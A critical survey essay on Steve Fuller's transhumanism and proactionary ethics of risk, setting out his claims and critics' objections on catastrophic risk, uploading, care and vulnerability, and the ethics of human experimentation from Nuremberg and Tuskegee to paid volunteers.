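# Criticisms of Steve Fuller's transhumanism and proactionary ethics

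## What Fuller proposes

Steve Fuller is a sociologist and philosopher of science at the University of Warwick. He defends a version of transhumanism, the view that humans should use science and technology to go beyond their present biological limits. He combines it with an ethics of risk that he calls proactionary, which holds that people do better to treat risk as an opportunity than to fear it as a threat. The ethics is based on a religious view that humans bear the image of God and grow into it through science. Critics have objected to the amount of risk Fuller would accept and to his readiness to enlist people as experimental subjects, and some also reject the theology.

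### From the study of knowledge to the remaking of the knower

Fuller trained in the history, philosophy and sociology of science at Columbia, Cambridge and Pittsburgh, according to the biography in Singularity Weblog's *Prof. Steve Fuller on Transhumanism*. He made his name in social epistemology, the study of how society should organise the pursuit of knowledge. He founded the journal *Social Epistemology* in 1987 and published a book with the same title a year later. Lynch (2016), in *Social Epistemology Transformed*, divides his career into stages. At first Fuller argued that someone has to decide how to organise inquiry, since every arrangement has drawbacks, and that philosophers who opt out are neglecting their job. He then pressed for the public to have more say over what scientists work on. In *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District*, a 2005 American court case, he testified in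 favour of including intelligent design in school science lessons. The latest stage came after this testimony, when, Lynch writes, Fuller called for human experimentation on the largest possible scale.

Fuller's move to transhumanism is smaller than it looks, because if people may choose how to organise knowledge, they may also ask what sort of creature should do the knowing. Malapi-Nelson (2018), in *On a Study of Steve Fuller*, describes the move in roughly those terms, as a shift from theories of knowledge to what becomes possible when the knower changes.

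Fuller developed these ideas in three books: *Humanity 2.0* (2011), *Preparing for Life in Humanity 2.0* (2012) and *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the last written with Veronika Lipińska. "Humanity 2.0" is his name for the human condition once people redesign their bodies or leave them behind. In 2014, answering students' questions in *A Dialogue Concerning Humanity 2.0* by Brown, Dwinnel and colleagues, he treated "human" as a standard that a being meets or fails to meet. He expected some animals and machines to meet it eventually, and pointed out that people had taken a long time to generally agree that every *Homo sapiens* counts as human.

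In his 2013 essay *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura*, Fuller describes two ways forward: editing our genes, or moving our minds out of the body and into some other medium. He compares them to a genetically improved horse and a car, between which an investor might have had to choose in 1900. He seems to favor the second option, the car. In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, a reply to critics of his own 2022 book on transhumanism, Sorgner reports that Fuller found Sorgner's position "bioconservative" and "cishuman", a coinage modeled on "cisgender".

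In *Knowledge* (2015), Fuller developed the programme into a general theory of knowledge. He turned to death in *Nietzschean Meditations* (2019) and discussed the book's themes on the Futures Podcast, in *Dawn of the Transhuman Era w/ Prof. Steve Fuller* (2020). There he presented transhumanism as a religion based on science and recommended a "death-based approach to life". Lynch (2021), in *Zombie Epistemology*, reads *Nietzschean Meditations* as an attempt to clear away self-imposed obstacles to a collective plan for the future. In *To Judge and To Justify* (2024), Fuller returned to the university and the skills it ought to teach.

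### Two principles and one treatment

Under the precautionary principle, the possibility of serious harm is a reason to restrain an action even before anyone has proved the harm. The principle has no single official wording. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The later Wingspread Declaration drops the word "serious" and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The philosopher Britt Holbrook explains in Briggle, Fuller and colleagues (2013), *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"*, that the European Commission may invoke the principle when an action might cause harm and scientists are unsure how much. The action's proponent then has to reduce the uncertainty.

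The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle as a reply to the precautionary principle. He set out a first draft in *The Proactionary Principle* after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. The draft's central claim is that the benefits lost by not acting count as much as the harms risked by acting. In the revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), More starts from people's freedom to innovate and infers that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict it. The rest is mostly a procedure for making decisions. Officials should treat natural and technological risks on the same basis, and should consider restrictions only where the possible harm is both significantly probable and severe. Any restriction should be proportionate to the likely effects and reviewed later. The 2005 version also includes a rule, not listed in the first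 draft, that decision makers should take account of everyone the decision may affect.

Fuller's own statement of the principle, in a 2014 interview, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, is looser. He likened precaution to the Hippocratic oath extended to the whole environment, and proaction to "No pain, no gain". He would keep precaution as what he called a side constraint. The proactionary principle would govern innovation in general, and anyone who wanted caution in a particular case would have to argue for it. He said this was roughly the reverse of EU law.

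Suppose a company has a gene therapy that may slow ageing and has worked in mice. Nobody knows whether it will cause cancers in people ten years later, but two hundred healthy adults who understand this want to take it.

A regulator who follows the precautionary principle first considers the risk of cancer. The harm would be serious and perhaps irreversible, and the science is unsettled, so the company has to show that the danger is small before it treats anyone, even if the volunteers are willing. The regulator need not ban the trial, but she might ask for longer animal studies, or for a trial with ten volunteers before one with two hundred.

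More's rules put the burden of proof on her. She has to show that the cancers are reasonably likely as well as severe, and weigh them against all the people who will grow frail and die while the trial is delayed. If the company can limit the damage, for example by screening for tumours early, she should give the harm correspondingly less weight.

Fuller's writings point to the same verdict as More's, with some additions. He holds that laboratory experiments, simulations and even clinical trials yield only a map, and that real knowledge of an innovation comes from using it where it is meant to work. The volunteers therefore produce knowledge that is valuable to everyone else. He has discussed a real proposal of this kind, seasteading, in a Guardian essay that survives as the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*. Research ships would float just outside the territorial waters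 of countries such as the United States, and vetted individuals would contract privately to take part in experiments too risky for ordinary institutional approval. Fuller's condition was that the organisers publish all the results, good or bad. He would add compensation for the people the experiments harm.

### A state that promotes

More already preferred compensation to prohibition, but Fuller changes the role of government. More's text is libertarian in spirit. He prizes people's freedom to innovate, treats restriction as the main threat to that freedom, and relies on the common law to make those who cause injuries pay for them. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, published in a handbook for centre-left parties, Fuller (2014) argued that the proactionary principle should be the default for welfare legislation.

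Fuller criticises defenders of the welfare state for presenting it as protection. He blames the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people who did not know their own place in society would choose arrangements in which nobody fares too badly, even if this limited how well anyone could do. Fuller thinks this bases our response to uncertainty on fear. A proactionary state would instead promote people, preparing them to seize opportunities. He says that only entrepreneurs are currently permitted to take risks openly, and he wants to spread their attitude through the whole population.

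Fuller compares humanity to a "seasoned gambler" who keeps raising the stakes, suffers only bearable losses and learns from each one. He credits More with the idea that calculated risk-taking raises humans above other creatures, but More's 2005 text contains little of this. If the gambler is the species, the people harmed by a lost bet may not be those who benefit from a later win. Fuller accepts this, telling the students in Brown and colleagues' dialogue that those who dare win, but that the winners may be others with whom we identify, perhaps in a later generation. In the welfare-state essay, he accordingly asks people to regard everything they value as negotiable, including their own lives. In return, the state would monitor and publicise the consequences of risk-taking, compensate those injured, and honour what risk-takers leave behind.

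Fuller regards all this as a return to an older tradition. In the Breakthrough Institute interview he traced an American "proactionary state" through the Progressive movement and the New Deal to the Great Society of the 1960s, when the federal government openly experimented on the population, for instance by busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix classes and races. He said the final chapter of *The Proactionary Imperative* may be read as proposing the next step. In the first part of the interview, *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One* (2014), he said he had no objection in principle to coercive power so long as those who wield it state a positive goal by which others can judge them. He also told the students that autonomy is a basic condition of humanity and that "the people themselves need to say yes", by which he meant a vote.

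### Up-wingers and down-wingers

Fuller's programme appeals to both libertarians and believers in a strong state. It fits badly into the usual political categories, which he expects to change. His terms for the new divide, "up-wingers" and "down-wingers", come from the Iranian futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 and published the manifesto *Upwingers* in 1973. Up-wingers accept no human predicament as permanent, while down-wingers think nature sets limits that people ought to respect.

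Fuller argues that left and right are already split. The left contains technocrats, who want experts to plan society from above, and communitarians, who want to build it from below. The right contains libertarians and traditionalists. He predicts that the technocrats will join the libertarians at the "up" pole, which he colours black for the sky, and that the communitarians will join the traditionalists at the "down" or green pole. He cited Pope Francis's environmentalism as an early sign of the second alliance because it sounds progressive but, on Fuller's reading, aims to restore a natural order. He was less sure that up-wingers could win elections, because rich libertarians in Silicon Valley were moving beyond the control of states while technocrats still depended on trade unions and other interest groups.

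In the 2013 exchange that Briggle and colleagues published, Fuller argues that attitudes to risk divide people deeply because the precautionary and proactionary principles rest on rival views of what a human being is for. Precautionaries hold that humans belong to a larger whole called nature and find meaning in accepting this. Proactionaries hold that nature has no meaning until humans use it for their own ends. Fuller allows that most people will negotiate a position in between, but says they start from one side or the other.

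### The case in four claims

Fuller does not lay his argument out in numbered steps, but the essays and interviews support four claims.

1. Progress has come through risk. Much of the path-breaking research on humans and other mammals before about 1980, Fuller writes in the Guardian essay, would meet serious objections from today's review boards, or an outright ban. He concedes that opponents of new technology were often right about its costs. The car did foul the air and cut people off from nature. But catalytic converters and stricter laws dealt with the worst of it, and people came to value speed and convenience above anything a horse could offer. He even finds a use for error: promoters of huge engineering projects overrate the benefits, which makes up for underrating the costs, and so the projects get finished. In *Knowledge*, as Lynch reports, the model is Karl Popper's philosophy of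 science, in which inquiry advances by making mistakes and correcting them.

2. Excessive protection also harms people. More had argued that a precautionary past would have had no chlorinated water and no X-rays. Fuller adds a point about inheritance. The precautionary principle descends from German forestry of the early nineteenth century, which required each generation to leave the next a comparable supply of wood. He finds this patronising, because it assumes that children will want what their parents had, and he thinks most innovation began with people who found the available resources inadequate. At the limit, a species that refuses to change in a changing world invites its own extinction. He has put the point more bluntly in conversation with the science writer John Horgan. Revkin, in *Meet "Death of Science" author John Horgan and Steve Fuller*, quotes him as saying that "we get very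 hyped up about future generations", and reports his advice to let go of many worries about how present science and technology might affect them.

3. Citizens have a right, and perhaps a duty, to take part in science. This is the claim of the last chapter of *The Proactionary Imperative*, which Fuller summarised in 2014 as making the public "scientifically enfranchised". People would see themselves as partners in research in the normal course of their lives, and would hold property rights in their own genomes, an idea he and Lipińska call hedgenetics. His example was Facebook, which had altered the news feeds of some 700,000 users to study their emotional responses. Fuller thought the fault lay mainly in the presentation. Had the company told users plainly that they could have the findings for their own purposes, he guessed, most would have welcomed the research.

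4. Humans are gods in the making. The phrase comes from *Knowledge*, but the idea is older in his work. In 2013 he asked whether we are animals with overgrown brains or "deities in need of more resources", and gave the second answer to the proactionaries. A year later he explained it to the students through the medieval theologian John Duns Scotus, who held that words such as "good" and "knowing" mean the same when we apply them to God as when we apply them to ourselves. God simply has more of what they name. The difference between human and divine is then one of degree, and Fuller sees science and technology as the means of closing it. Lynch notes that Fuller allows a weaker reading, on which God's existence is only a useful assumption that moves people to transform the world as if someone had made it for them. This fourth claim gives the first three their direction, since it says what the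 risks are for. It also leads Fuller to a theodicy, an account of why a good God allows evil, which he extends to the costs of human progress.

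## Whether catastrophic risk can be treated as an opportunity

Fuller's argument for taking more risk has three premises: the benefits of past gambles outweighed the harms, people can repair the damage and learn from it when a gamble fails, and the benefits still ahead are large and attainable. If all three hold, a society that treats uncertain dangers as opportunities should usually do better than one that treats them as threats. Fuller does not mean that it would be safer. In *A Response to Michael Crow*, Fuller (2015) wrote that the future of the human condition, by which he meant people's flourishing and not their "sheer survival", depends on which attitude they adopt.

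The philosopher Robert Frodeman attacks the first two premises in *Blank and Pitiless*, his 2020 review of *Nietzschean Meditations* for *Issues in Science and Technology*. He still calls Fuller the leading philosopher of transhumanism and finds the book brilliant in places. Lynch and Sorgner say more about the third premise.

### Who judges the past gambles

Frodeman reads Fuller as thinking that the industrial revolution harmed many people but that, in hindsight, we can all agree it was worth it. Frodeman doubts that everyone would agree, since the workers who died in the mills would probably not have agreed to die for the pleasure of later generations. He also suspects Fuller of Whiggish history, which treats every event, good or bad, as a necessary step towards a glorious present.

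Whether anyone may impose such losses without consent is a separate question. Frodeman's point is a fairly narrow test of the premise. The workers' objection does not prove that the losses exceeded the gains, but agreement among people alive today is not a fair measure either, because it leaves out the people who lost most.

Fuller's own account of hindsight adds to the difficulty. In the welfare-state essay, Fuller says the car won out over its critics because a new generation was born adapted to it. If people come to value whatever they grow up with, their approval is weak evidence that the change was worth it. They might have approved just as much of a slower industrialisation with fewer deaths. Some gains do not depend on adapted tastes. A mill worker who had buried three children would have valued a world in which few children die. So the premise is true of some past gambles, but Fuller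 has to argue for it case by case, and to ask each time whether people could have had the same gain with less harm.

Fuller and Lipińska open *The Proactionary Imperative* by likening the psychology of modern progress to pyramid-scheme finance, in which each investor's success depends on recruiting others. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that this psychology lay behind the global financial crisis, but that over a longer period a version of it had vindicated the proactionary principle. The comparison weakens the premise, however. A pyramid scheme pays out until it runs out of recruits, so a long record of payments does not show that the scheme is sound.

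### Errors that nobody survives

The second premise comes from Popper's view that inquiry advances by correcting mistakes. Fuller has written that his social epistemology draws increasingly on Popper's project, which extended a theory of science into a general political philosophy. In *How to Be a Bioconservative Transhumanist*, he credits Popper with showing that scientists can always generate radically new evidence if they are willing to risk enough of what they believe. Fuller's proactionary ethics applies the same idea to society, where a new technology is like a bold theory and the harm it does is like a failed test from which people learn what to do next.

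A scientist who tests a theory normally risks only the theory. Karl Popper liked to say that we let our theories die in our place. But people who test a technology on a whole society risk that society, including the people who would have learned from the result. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper opposed attempts to redesign society all at once and defended "piecemeal" reform, meaning changes small enough for people to notice and correct mistakes.

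Frodeman argues that the scale of modern technology has made this difference decisive. Since the atomic bomb, humans have had the means to destroy themselves, and their tools have kept growing more powerful. His other example is "gray goo", in which self-replicating nanomachines consume all the living matter on Earth. He says that no later benefit could outweigh such a loss and that Fuller does not take the possibility seriously. Gray goo is the weaker example, because the bomb already exists, while Frodeman gives no reason to think that anyone could build such machines. But his argument requires only a policy of repeatedly accepting gambles that carry some chance of ending humanity, even if that chance is low.

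Suppose that each gamble carries a 1% chance of human extinction, and that surviving one does not change the odds of the next. These numbers are invented for illustration, and neither Frodeman nor Fuller uses them. The chance of surviving 100 such gambles is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and extinction becomes more likely than not by the 69th. Any one of these bets may look attractive if the prize is large enough, but a society that accepts all 100 will probably destroy itself.

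By comparison, people who take a gamble with a 1% chance of destroying a tenth of the world's wealth should expect about one such loss over 100 rounds. After that loss, they would still have nine tenths of what they had, and they could find out what went wrong.

The calculation also bears on the first premise. In the 37% of cases where humanity survives, historians will look back on a hundred gambles and no extinctions, and may well conclude that boldness is worthwhile. They would reach the same conclusion whether each gamble had carried a 1% risk of extinction or none.

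Fuller could object that people get better at managing risks with practice. If they learned enough from each gamble to halve the danger of the next, they would have about a 98% chance of surviving the whole series. But since they could not learn from an extinction, they would have to learn from theory, near misses and trials small enough to fail safely, which is roughly what a precautionary regulator asks for.

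Fuller has a better reply, which is that a species that refuses to change also risks extinction. Suppose that standing still carries a 2% risk of extinction in each period and that gambling reduces it to 1%. A society that stands still then has about a 13% chance of surviving 100 periods, compared with 37% for one that gambles. The irreversibility argument therefore supports whichever course has the smaller chance of a permanent loss, even if that course is a gamble. But this reply only works for gambles that lower the danger, as developing a way to deflect asteroids might. It is not obvious that a drug that lengthens life would do so.

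Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that where precautionaries see irreversible loss, proactionaries think in terms of compensation for damages. But compensation would be impossible after human extinction, because no one would be left to pay or receive it.

None of this is an argument against taking risks from which people can recover. If the two hundred volunteers for the gene therapy develop cancers, that is a disaster for them, but doctors elsewhere will stop using the treatment and researchers will know more. Fuller's image of humanity as a gambler who "loses affordably" implies this limit, since no gambler can afford to lose everything. More's list of priorities is less clear. When officials choose among ways of reducing side effects, he tells them to put irreversible impacts ahead of transient ones, but also more certain threats ahead of less certain ones and immediate threats ahead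 of distant ones. The first rule raises the priority of a distant and uncertain threat of extinction, but the other two lower it.

The two sides may not be far apart in practice once both separate recoverable from unrecoverable losses. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles are not very different in policymaking. Fuller knows this argument but still treats the two as opposites, for what he calls normative clarity.

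### Catastrophes with survivors

Fuller (2018) discussed worst cases two years before Frodeman's review, in *In Praise of Precipitatory Governance as a (Meta-)Principle of Responsible Innovation*. He assumes that some harm will come whatever people do, and asks how they can get the most good out of it. His model is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, who in 1960 asked how humanity would rebuild after a nuclear war that killed perhaps a quarter to a half of the world's population. Kahn wanted governments to develop the technologies needed for rebuilding before any war. Fuller credits this way of thinking with the internet, which he describes as a network meant to keep working if a nuclear attack destroyed the telephone system. The war never came, but people still got the technology. Engineers who built the internet's forerunner, the ARPANET, have denied that they designed it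 to survive a nuclear attack.

Fuller applies the method to climate change. Assuming the Earth will warm by at least two degrees by the end of the century, he would ask which groups, institutions and technologies are unlikely to survive, and would treat them as ripe for investment now, to gain from the warming and not necessarily to prevent it. A catastrophe breaks habits that people would otherwise have kept. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that countries which industrialise late can do it faster, because they learn from the pioneers without inheriting their arrangements. Fuller thinks humanity after a catastrophe might have the same advantage over humanity before it, and he mentions how well West Germany and Japan did after losing the Second World War.

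West Germany and Japan, however, rebuilt with help from the United States, whose economy had survived the war. A global catastrophe might leave no country able to help. Fuller does require that the record of human knowledge remain relatively intact. He admits that this is not a trivial assumption, but thinks digital archives make it increasingly plausible, whatever one's view of "existential risk". Archives are useful only if people survive to read them, so his method, like Kahn's, could apply to a disaster that kills half of humanity but not to one that kills everybody. Fuller also concedes that destruction is creative only for those it leaves in power, and that his position comes "perilously close to reducing material harm to a failure of imagination".

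In the same article, Fuller argues that the opportunity costs of precaution should also be counted, since banning genetically modified organisms or cutting carbon emissions may hold back science and technology. He says the harm a precaution prevents and the harm it causes are equally speculative, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. In his view, people find the prevented harm more real only because it is tied to something they did.

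Fuller is right that forgone benefits count. Estimates of harms and of forgone benefits both depend on what would have happened otherwise, but they are not always equally uncertain. Climate scientists can estimate the warming from another decade of emissions fairly well, while nobody can say much about the inventions that cheaper energy would have brought. Delay also differs from extinction because people can often still have a postponed benefit later. Those who die in the meantime cannot, and that is a real harm of caution.

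Both sides used the coronavirus pandemic as an example. Hewitt (2020), in *Meditations on a Theme*, reviewed *Nietzschean Meditations* just as the World Health Organisation declared the pandemic. Hewitt, a former student of Fuller's who declares the conflict of interest, thought events had shown the book to be prescient, and that scientific risk-taking on humans and animals seemed "highly desirable" in such a catastrophe. Frodeman, writing later that year, took the virus as a reminder that "nature bats last" and that transhumanists are naive about how far people can control the world.

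Hewitt's point is strong for research that might end an emergency already under way, because people die each day it is delayed, while a failed vaccine trial harms a limited number. The point does not extend to risk-taking in general, and it would be perverse to apply it to research that could start a pandemic. Nor does the virus support Frodeman's case for slowing technology down, since vaccines are technology too.

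On the Futures Podcast in June 2020, a listener asked Fuller whether any technology deserved precaution, giving the example of experiments to make bioweapons deadlier. Fuller said he did not want deadlier bioweapons, but that countries develop them because they feel threatened, and that the biology behind them probably has wonderful uses too. He thought an international agreement to stop building certain weapons might work if every country signed it, but had no general answer beyond that. His point about enforcement is sensible. He also grants that people should give up some experiments altogether, but does not explain how to tell which ones.

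Fuller was less patient with existential risk as a cause. He complained that when transhumanists try to think collectively, they come up only with a shared threat from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He accused the philosopher Nick Bostrom of promoting superintelligence while raising money to warn against it. Even if that accusation is fair, it has no bearing on how large the danger is. Fuller said in the same interview that humans, in trying to become godlike, "might bumble our way into extinction".

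### How attainable the benefits are

A gamble with a terrible downside might be worth considering if the benefit were large and likely, but Lynch doubts that it is likely. In *Nietzschean Meditations*, Fuller tells transhumanists that they have a zombie problem. By zombies he means ordinary people who expect to live no more than a hundred years, think this natural and desirable, expect big changes to do more harm than good, and regard a digital afterlife as a delusion. Lynch takes these beliefs one at a time and mostly defends the zombies, although he does not think most of them find a short life desirable.

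Lynch is bluntest about the digital afterlife. People believe they could move a mind into a computer because they picture intelligence as software, which can run on any suitable machine. He replies that the brain is not a computer and intelligence is not a program. Many philosophers would dispute this, but uploading requires more than an intelligent machine. A machine could reason as well as a person without being any particular person, and people who hope to escape death want to survive as themselves. Fuller's view is similar. On the podcast, he called uploading, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil describes it, philosophically problematic because people struggle to see how consciousness could be turned into a stream of information.

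Lynch's case against leaving the solar system rests on physics. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun, is about four light-years away, and the probes now at the edge of the solar system would take 80,000 years to get there. Lasers might push a probe the size of a postage stamp to a tenth of the speed of light, cutting the journey to forty years, but it would be too small to carry people. Even astronauts going only to Mars would have to survive there for 500 days before the planets lined up for the return. An uploaded mind would not need food or air on the way to another star, so the hope of interstellar travel depends heavily on uploading. Lynch also quotes Fuller's suggestion that mind will eventually reverse the second law of thermodynamics, the law that disorder in a closed system does not decrease, and calls it foolhardy to rely on this.

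Lynch's most useful point is that any programme needing centuries of research first needs a civilisation that lasts for centuries, which he thinks requires some form of precaution. He notes that nearly half of humanity owes its existence to fertiliser made with fossil fuels, and adds that taking precautions would itself require "quite the proactionary social movement". He and Fuller disagree less about this century than the talk of zombies suggests. On the podcast, Fuller recommended ecomodernism, a high-tech environmentalism in which people do more with less and stop depending on fossil fuels, and complained that transhumanists seem to have written off the Earth.

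In the second part of his article, Lynch argues that transhumanism relies on the "deep pockets and idiosyncratic projects" of tycoons. He accuses Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos of taking space exploration out of the hands of representative democracy, and compares them with Stephen Wolfram, who funds and publishes his own physics research and so avoids review by other cosmologists. This matters for the second premise as well as the third, because Popper's method depends on critics who can tell a researcher that he is wrong, and a patron who owns the project can ignore them. Fuller's demand that experimenters publish all their results would help if someone could enforce it.

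Lynch admits that he may be one of the many people who have wrongly called a technology impossible. He answers that many predicted technologies also never arrived, and that people still have to plan with the best projections they have. He concludes that a programme which needs wormholes or computers that preserve consciousness is as much a leap of faith as belief in God, and that those who believe in the programme should do the work.

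Sorgner's disagreement with Fuller is harder for transhumanists to dismiss because Sorgner is one of them. He expects enhancement to come through genes, medicine and implants, in beings that remain biological. Fuller objects that this ties transhumanism to whatever scientists currently think possible, and that a limit we could overcome will seem fixed to anyone who never looks for a way past it. Such limits have moved before. Doctors had mostly helped patients through the stages of a natural life until the nineteenth century, when the physiologist Claude Bernard gave medicine the goal of conquering death. Francis Bacon introduced experiments because the normal course of things may give a limited idea of what can happen.

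Sorgner answers that he never ruled out persons made of silicon, but thinks them unlikely in the near future. He sees no alternative to basing his reflections on current science. He grants that new discoveries will surely overturn some of it, but says nobody can tell which parts, and he regards predictions about the world in a hundred years as science fiction. Fuller had also called Sorgner's plan for a European body to collect personal data "incredibly utopian". Sorgner replies that China already runs something comparable.

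Sorgner's argument is the stronger one for assessing a gamble. Fuller shows that uploading may turn out to be possible, which Sorgner accepts. But someone deciding how much to risk on it needs to know how likely it is and what would be sacrificed for it, and past surprises in science don't settle either question. If the limits of the possible are as unsettled as Fuller thinks, then the limits of what can go wrong are unsettled too. Fuller said on the podcast that there was a good chance things would not work out, that there might be "a lot of carnage along the way", and that the risk could still be worth taking. This is more honest than the usual transhumanist forecast, but it also weakens his case, because a less likely benefit justifies less risk.

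### Vulnerability and care

Frodeman thinks that even success would be a disaster, and he regards this as his decisive objection. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he holds that being human means caring for things and being cared for. Immortals would take care of themselves, so caring for them would make no sense. He also argues that solidarity and political action come partly from a shared sense of vulnerability. Transhumanists treat every limitation as a weakness to remove, and he thinks that in removing them all we would "lose ourselves". He adds that Fuller's idea of what distinguishes humans amounts to skill with technology and leaves out compassion and honesty. Fuller's remarks on the podcast give this criticism some support, since he listed consciousness, rationality, control and comprehension as the things transhumanists want to amplify.

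The argument about care applies only to beings that nothing can hurt, and no version of transhumanism offers those. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey wants people to live indefinitely in their biological bodies, but someone who never aged could still drown or lose a child. An uploaded mind would depend on electricity and on whoever maintained the machine. Frodeman extends his worry to lesser goals such as doubling our lifespan, but average life expectancy worldwide has more than doubled since 1900, mostly because fewer children die, and parents still care for their children. It also does not follow that people should preserve a weakness because it gives rise to something good, since caring for a sick friend includes wanting the illness to end.

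Frodeman is more convincing when he says that older people who never died would disrupt the relations between generations. But Fuller has made much the same point. He said on the podcast that radical new ideas tend to come from new generations who lack the "baggage of history", and that a population of healthy Methuselahs with perfect memories would be a nightmare for the young. He also said that a finite life gives people a reason to decide what to do with it, and dismissed the transhumanist picture of endless experience as a consumer paradise. In his view, people who could live forever might therefore have a duty to die, or at least to colonise another planet. He agrees with Frodeman that endings matter, but he wants people to choose their own, whereas Frodeman thinks that a limit we could set aside would no longer have the same effect.

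Solidarity can fail long before anyone becomes immortal. If it depends on shared vulnerability, it will weaken as soon as some people escape dangers that others still face. Fuller told the Breakthrough Institute that the response to people who want to remain unenhanced and keep their human dignity is a bigger threat to our sense of humanity than unemployment caused by robots.

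## Who bears the risk: experimental subjects and eugenics

Even if humanity is sure to survive a risky experiment, some people must be its first subjects. In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Lipińska want volunteers to be free, at the very least, to join cutting-edge research. The bioethicist Carl Elliott thinks they want much more. His 2014 review of the book was published as both "More, or less, than human?" and "A manifesto for playing god with human evolution", and the Genetic Literacy Project, a science news site, republished part of it. Elliott quotes the book as saying that proactionaries "might well seek" long-term benefits for those who survived a "revolutionary regime", even one that allowed many harms. Such a regime would need "mass surveillance and experimentation", and many people "may turn out to have been used or sacrificed for science".

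Elliott chose the quoted fragments and linked them himself, so they do not establish what the book recommends. "Might" could introduce a prediction about what some proactionaries would accept, and the people "sacrificed" could be volunteers whose trial went badly. But Fuller's other writings make the harsher reading plausible. In the welfare-state essay, he wants compensation for "those violated in the process", which suggests that they had not consented.

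A healthy adult who understands a trial and wants to join it has little to complain about if it fails. That is harder to say of someone who joined because she needed the fee or was dying and had no other treatment, and it is plainly false of someone whom researchers used without asking.

### Why research has rules

Elliott objects that Fuller and Lipińska show little awareness of how their plans might sound to disabled people or ethnic minorities, even though abuses of such groups led to the present rules. *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska* (Scalambrino, 2014), a more sympathetic review, quotes Elliott's main objection: "the real issue is who exactly is expected to take those risks". Researchers without outside supervision have often chosen people who could not easily refuse, so anyone who wants to relax the supervision should explain why the risks would not fall on the same people again.

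American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in 1947, in their judgment on Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration-camp prisoners. Its first condition is that subjects consent voluntarily, without force or deceit, and know enough to decide. Even with consent, the Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable someone, except perhaps where the doctors are subjects too.

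In 1932, the US Public Health Service began a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, of about 400 Black men with syphilis, most of them poor, to see how the disease progressed untreated. Staff told the men they were receiving treatment for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. The study ended only in 1972, when a journalist exposed it. Two years later, Congress passed the law behind today's institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people.

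The Nuremberg Code was 25 years old when the Tuskegee study ended. It had not protected the men in Alabama, because no independent body had to check whether researchers were following it. This is the best argument for review boards, and Fuller does not deal with it. In an essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with technological risks, he says the Nazis turned a duty to take part in research into a way of punishing "undesirables", and that research ethics has since moved too far towards protection. He leaves out Tuskegee, which is more awkward for him because it happened in a democracy, during the decades in which he thinks the American state was most proactionary.

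### Volunteers who understand the danger

Fuller's case is strongest for informed volunteers. Barke (2005), in *Balancing Uncertain Risks and Benefits in Human Subjects Research*, found that review boards do handle uncertainty by adopting a version of the precautionary principle. Morris, Jussim and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is the Thing*, share Fuller's view that the boards have gone too far, and propose new principles to restore the balance between oversight and productive research.

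Fuller says that even defenders of the present codes generally concede that science would have advanced much more slowly under them over the past two centuries. The blogger Rick Searle asks for evidence. In Utopia or Dystopia's *God's a Hedge fund Manager, and I'm a Lab Rat*, he argues that if weak rules on experiments sped up medical progress, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is rough, because those countries differed from the United States in many other ways, but Searle is right that Fuller assumes weaker rules bring faster progress. A rule that delays one useful trial can also prevent a scandal that would have discouraged people from volunteering for later ones.

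In a 2017 essay for the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, Fuller argues for much more than faster approvals. He starts from William James's 1906 lecture "The Moral Equivalent of War", which looked for a peaceful outlet for people's willingness to risk their lives for something larger than themselves. Fuller proposes medical research as that outlet. He would lift the taboo on suicide so that people whose chances of survival are very uncertain could agree to an experiment, much as soldiers enlist knowing they may die. He says we should presume individuals capable of setting their own level of risk until someone proves otherwise.

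Searle noticed the same comparison with soldiers in the 2014 book. He worries that people would exchange their role as citizens for that of "a very sophisticated form of lab rat". The comparison partly supports Fuller, since we let adults accept deadly risks in war, mountaineering and firefighting. But it fails for the injured, because armies owe wounded soldiers medical care and a pension, while Fuller's institutions would have only limited liability. Fuller says that who pays for a subject "severely harmed but not killed" remains unsolved.

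The presumption of capacity also works badly for people who want to die. Many people who survive a suicidal crisis are later glad they did, so a wish to die is often a reason to check someone's judgement before accepting her consent. Fuller blames the legacy of Nuremberg for setting the bar for informed consent too high, but lowering it would not be enough to permit an experiment that would probably kill its subjects. The Nuremberg Code has a separate rule against such experiments, however well the subjects understand them.

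### Volunteers with few alternatives

A report by the French medical research institute Inserm (2022) describes research at the University of North Carolina on healthy volunteers in drug safety trials, including a project with 180 of them. The team found that these trials enrol disproportionate numbers of economically disadvantaged people of colour, and that traditional oversight gives inadequate guidance on such trials. Elliott asks who takes the risks, and even under current rules it is often poor people.

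Fuller and Lipińska reply that protecting people can also wrong them. In passages that Scalambrino quotes, they argue that putting preventing harm before providing benefit is humane only if disruption to your usual way of being is the worst thing that can happen to you. They would rather "teach people about the risks they already take" than shield them from opportunities. American rules on paying research subjects lend this some support, because they can leave the poor volunteers they are meant to protect with the same risk and less money. Federal regulations require researchers to minimise "the possibility of coercion or undue influence", and the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, reports that many people take this to rule out paying more than a token sum and bus fare.

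That is a good argument for paying volunteers properly, but it does not show that they are free to refuse or that they know what they are accepting. David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, object that the book would let everyone steer research by investing "economic and biological capital", however unequally informed they are. Somebody without savings has only her body to invest. A dying patient may reasonably accept a risk that would be foolish for a healthy person, but she depends on the researchers to tell her how small the chance of a cure is, and they want her to enrol.

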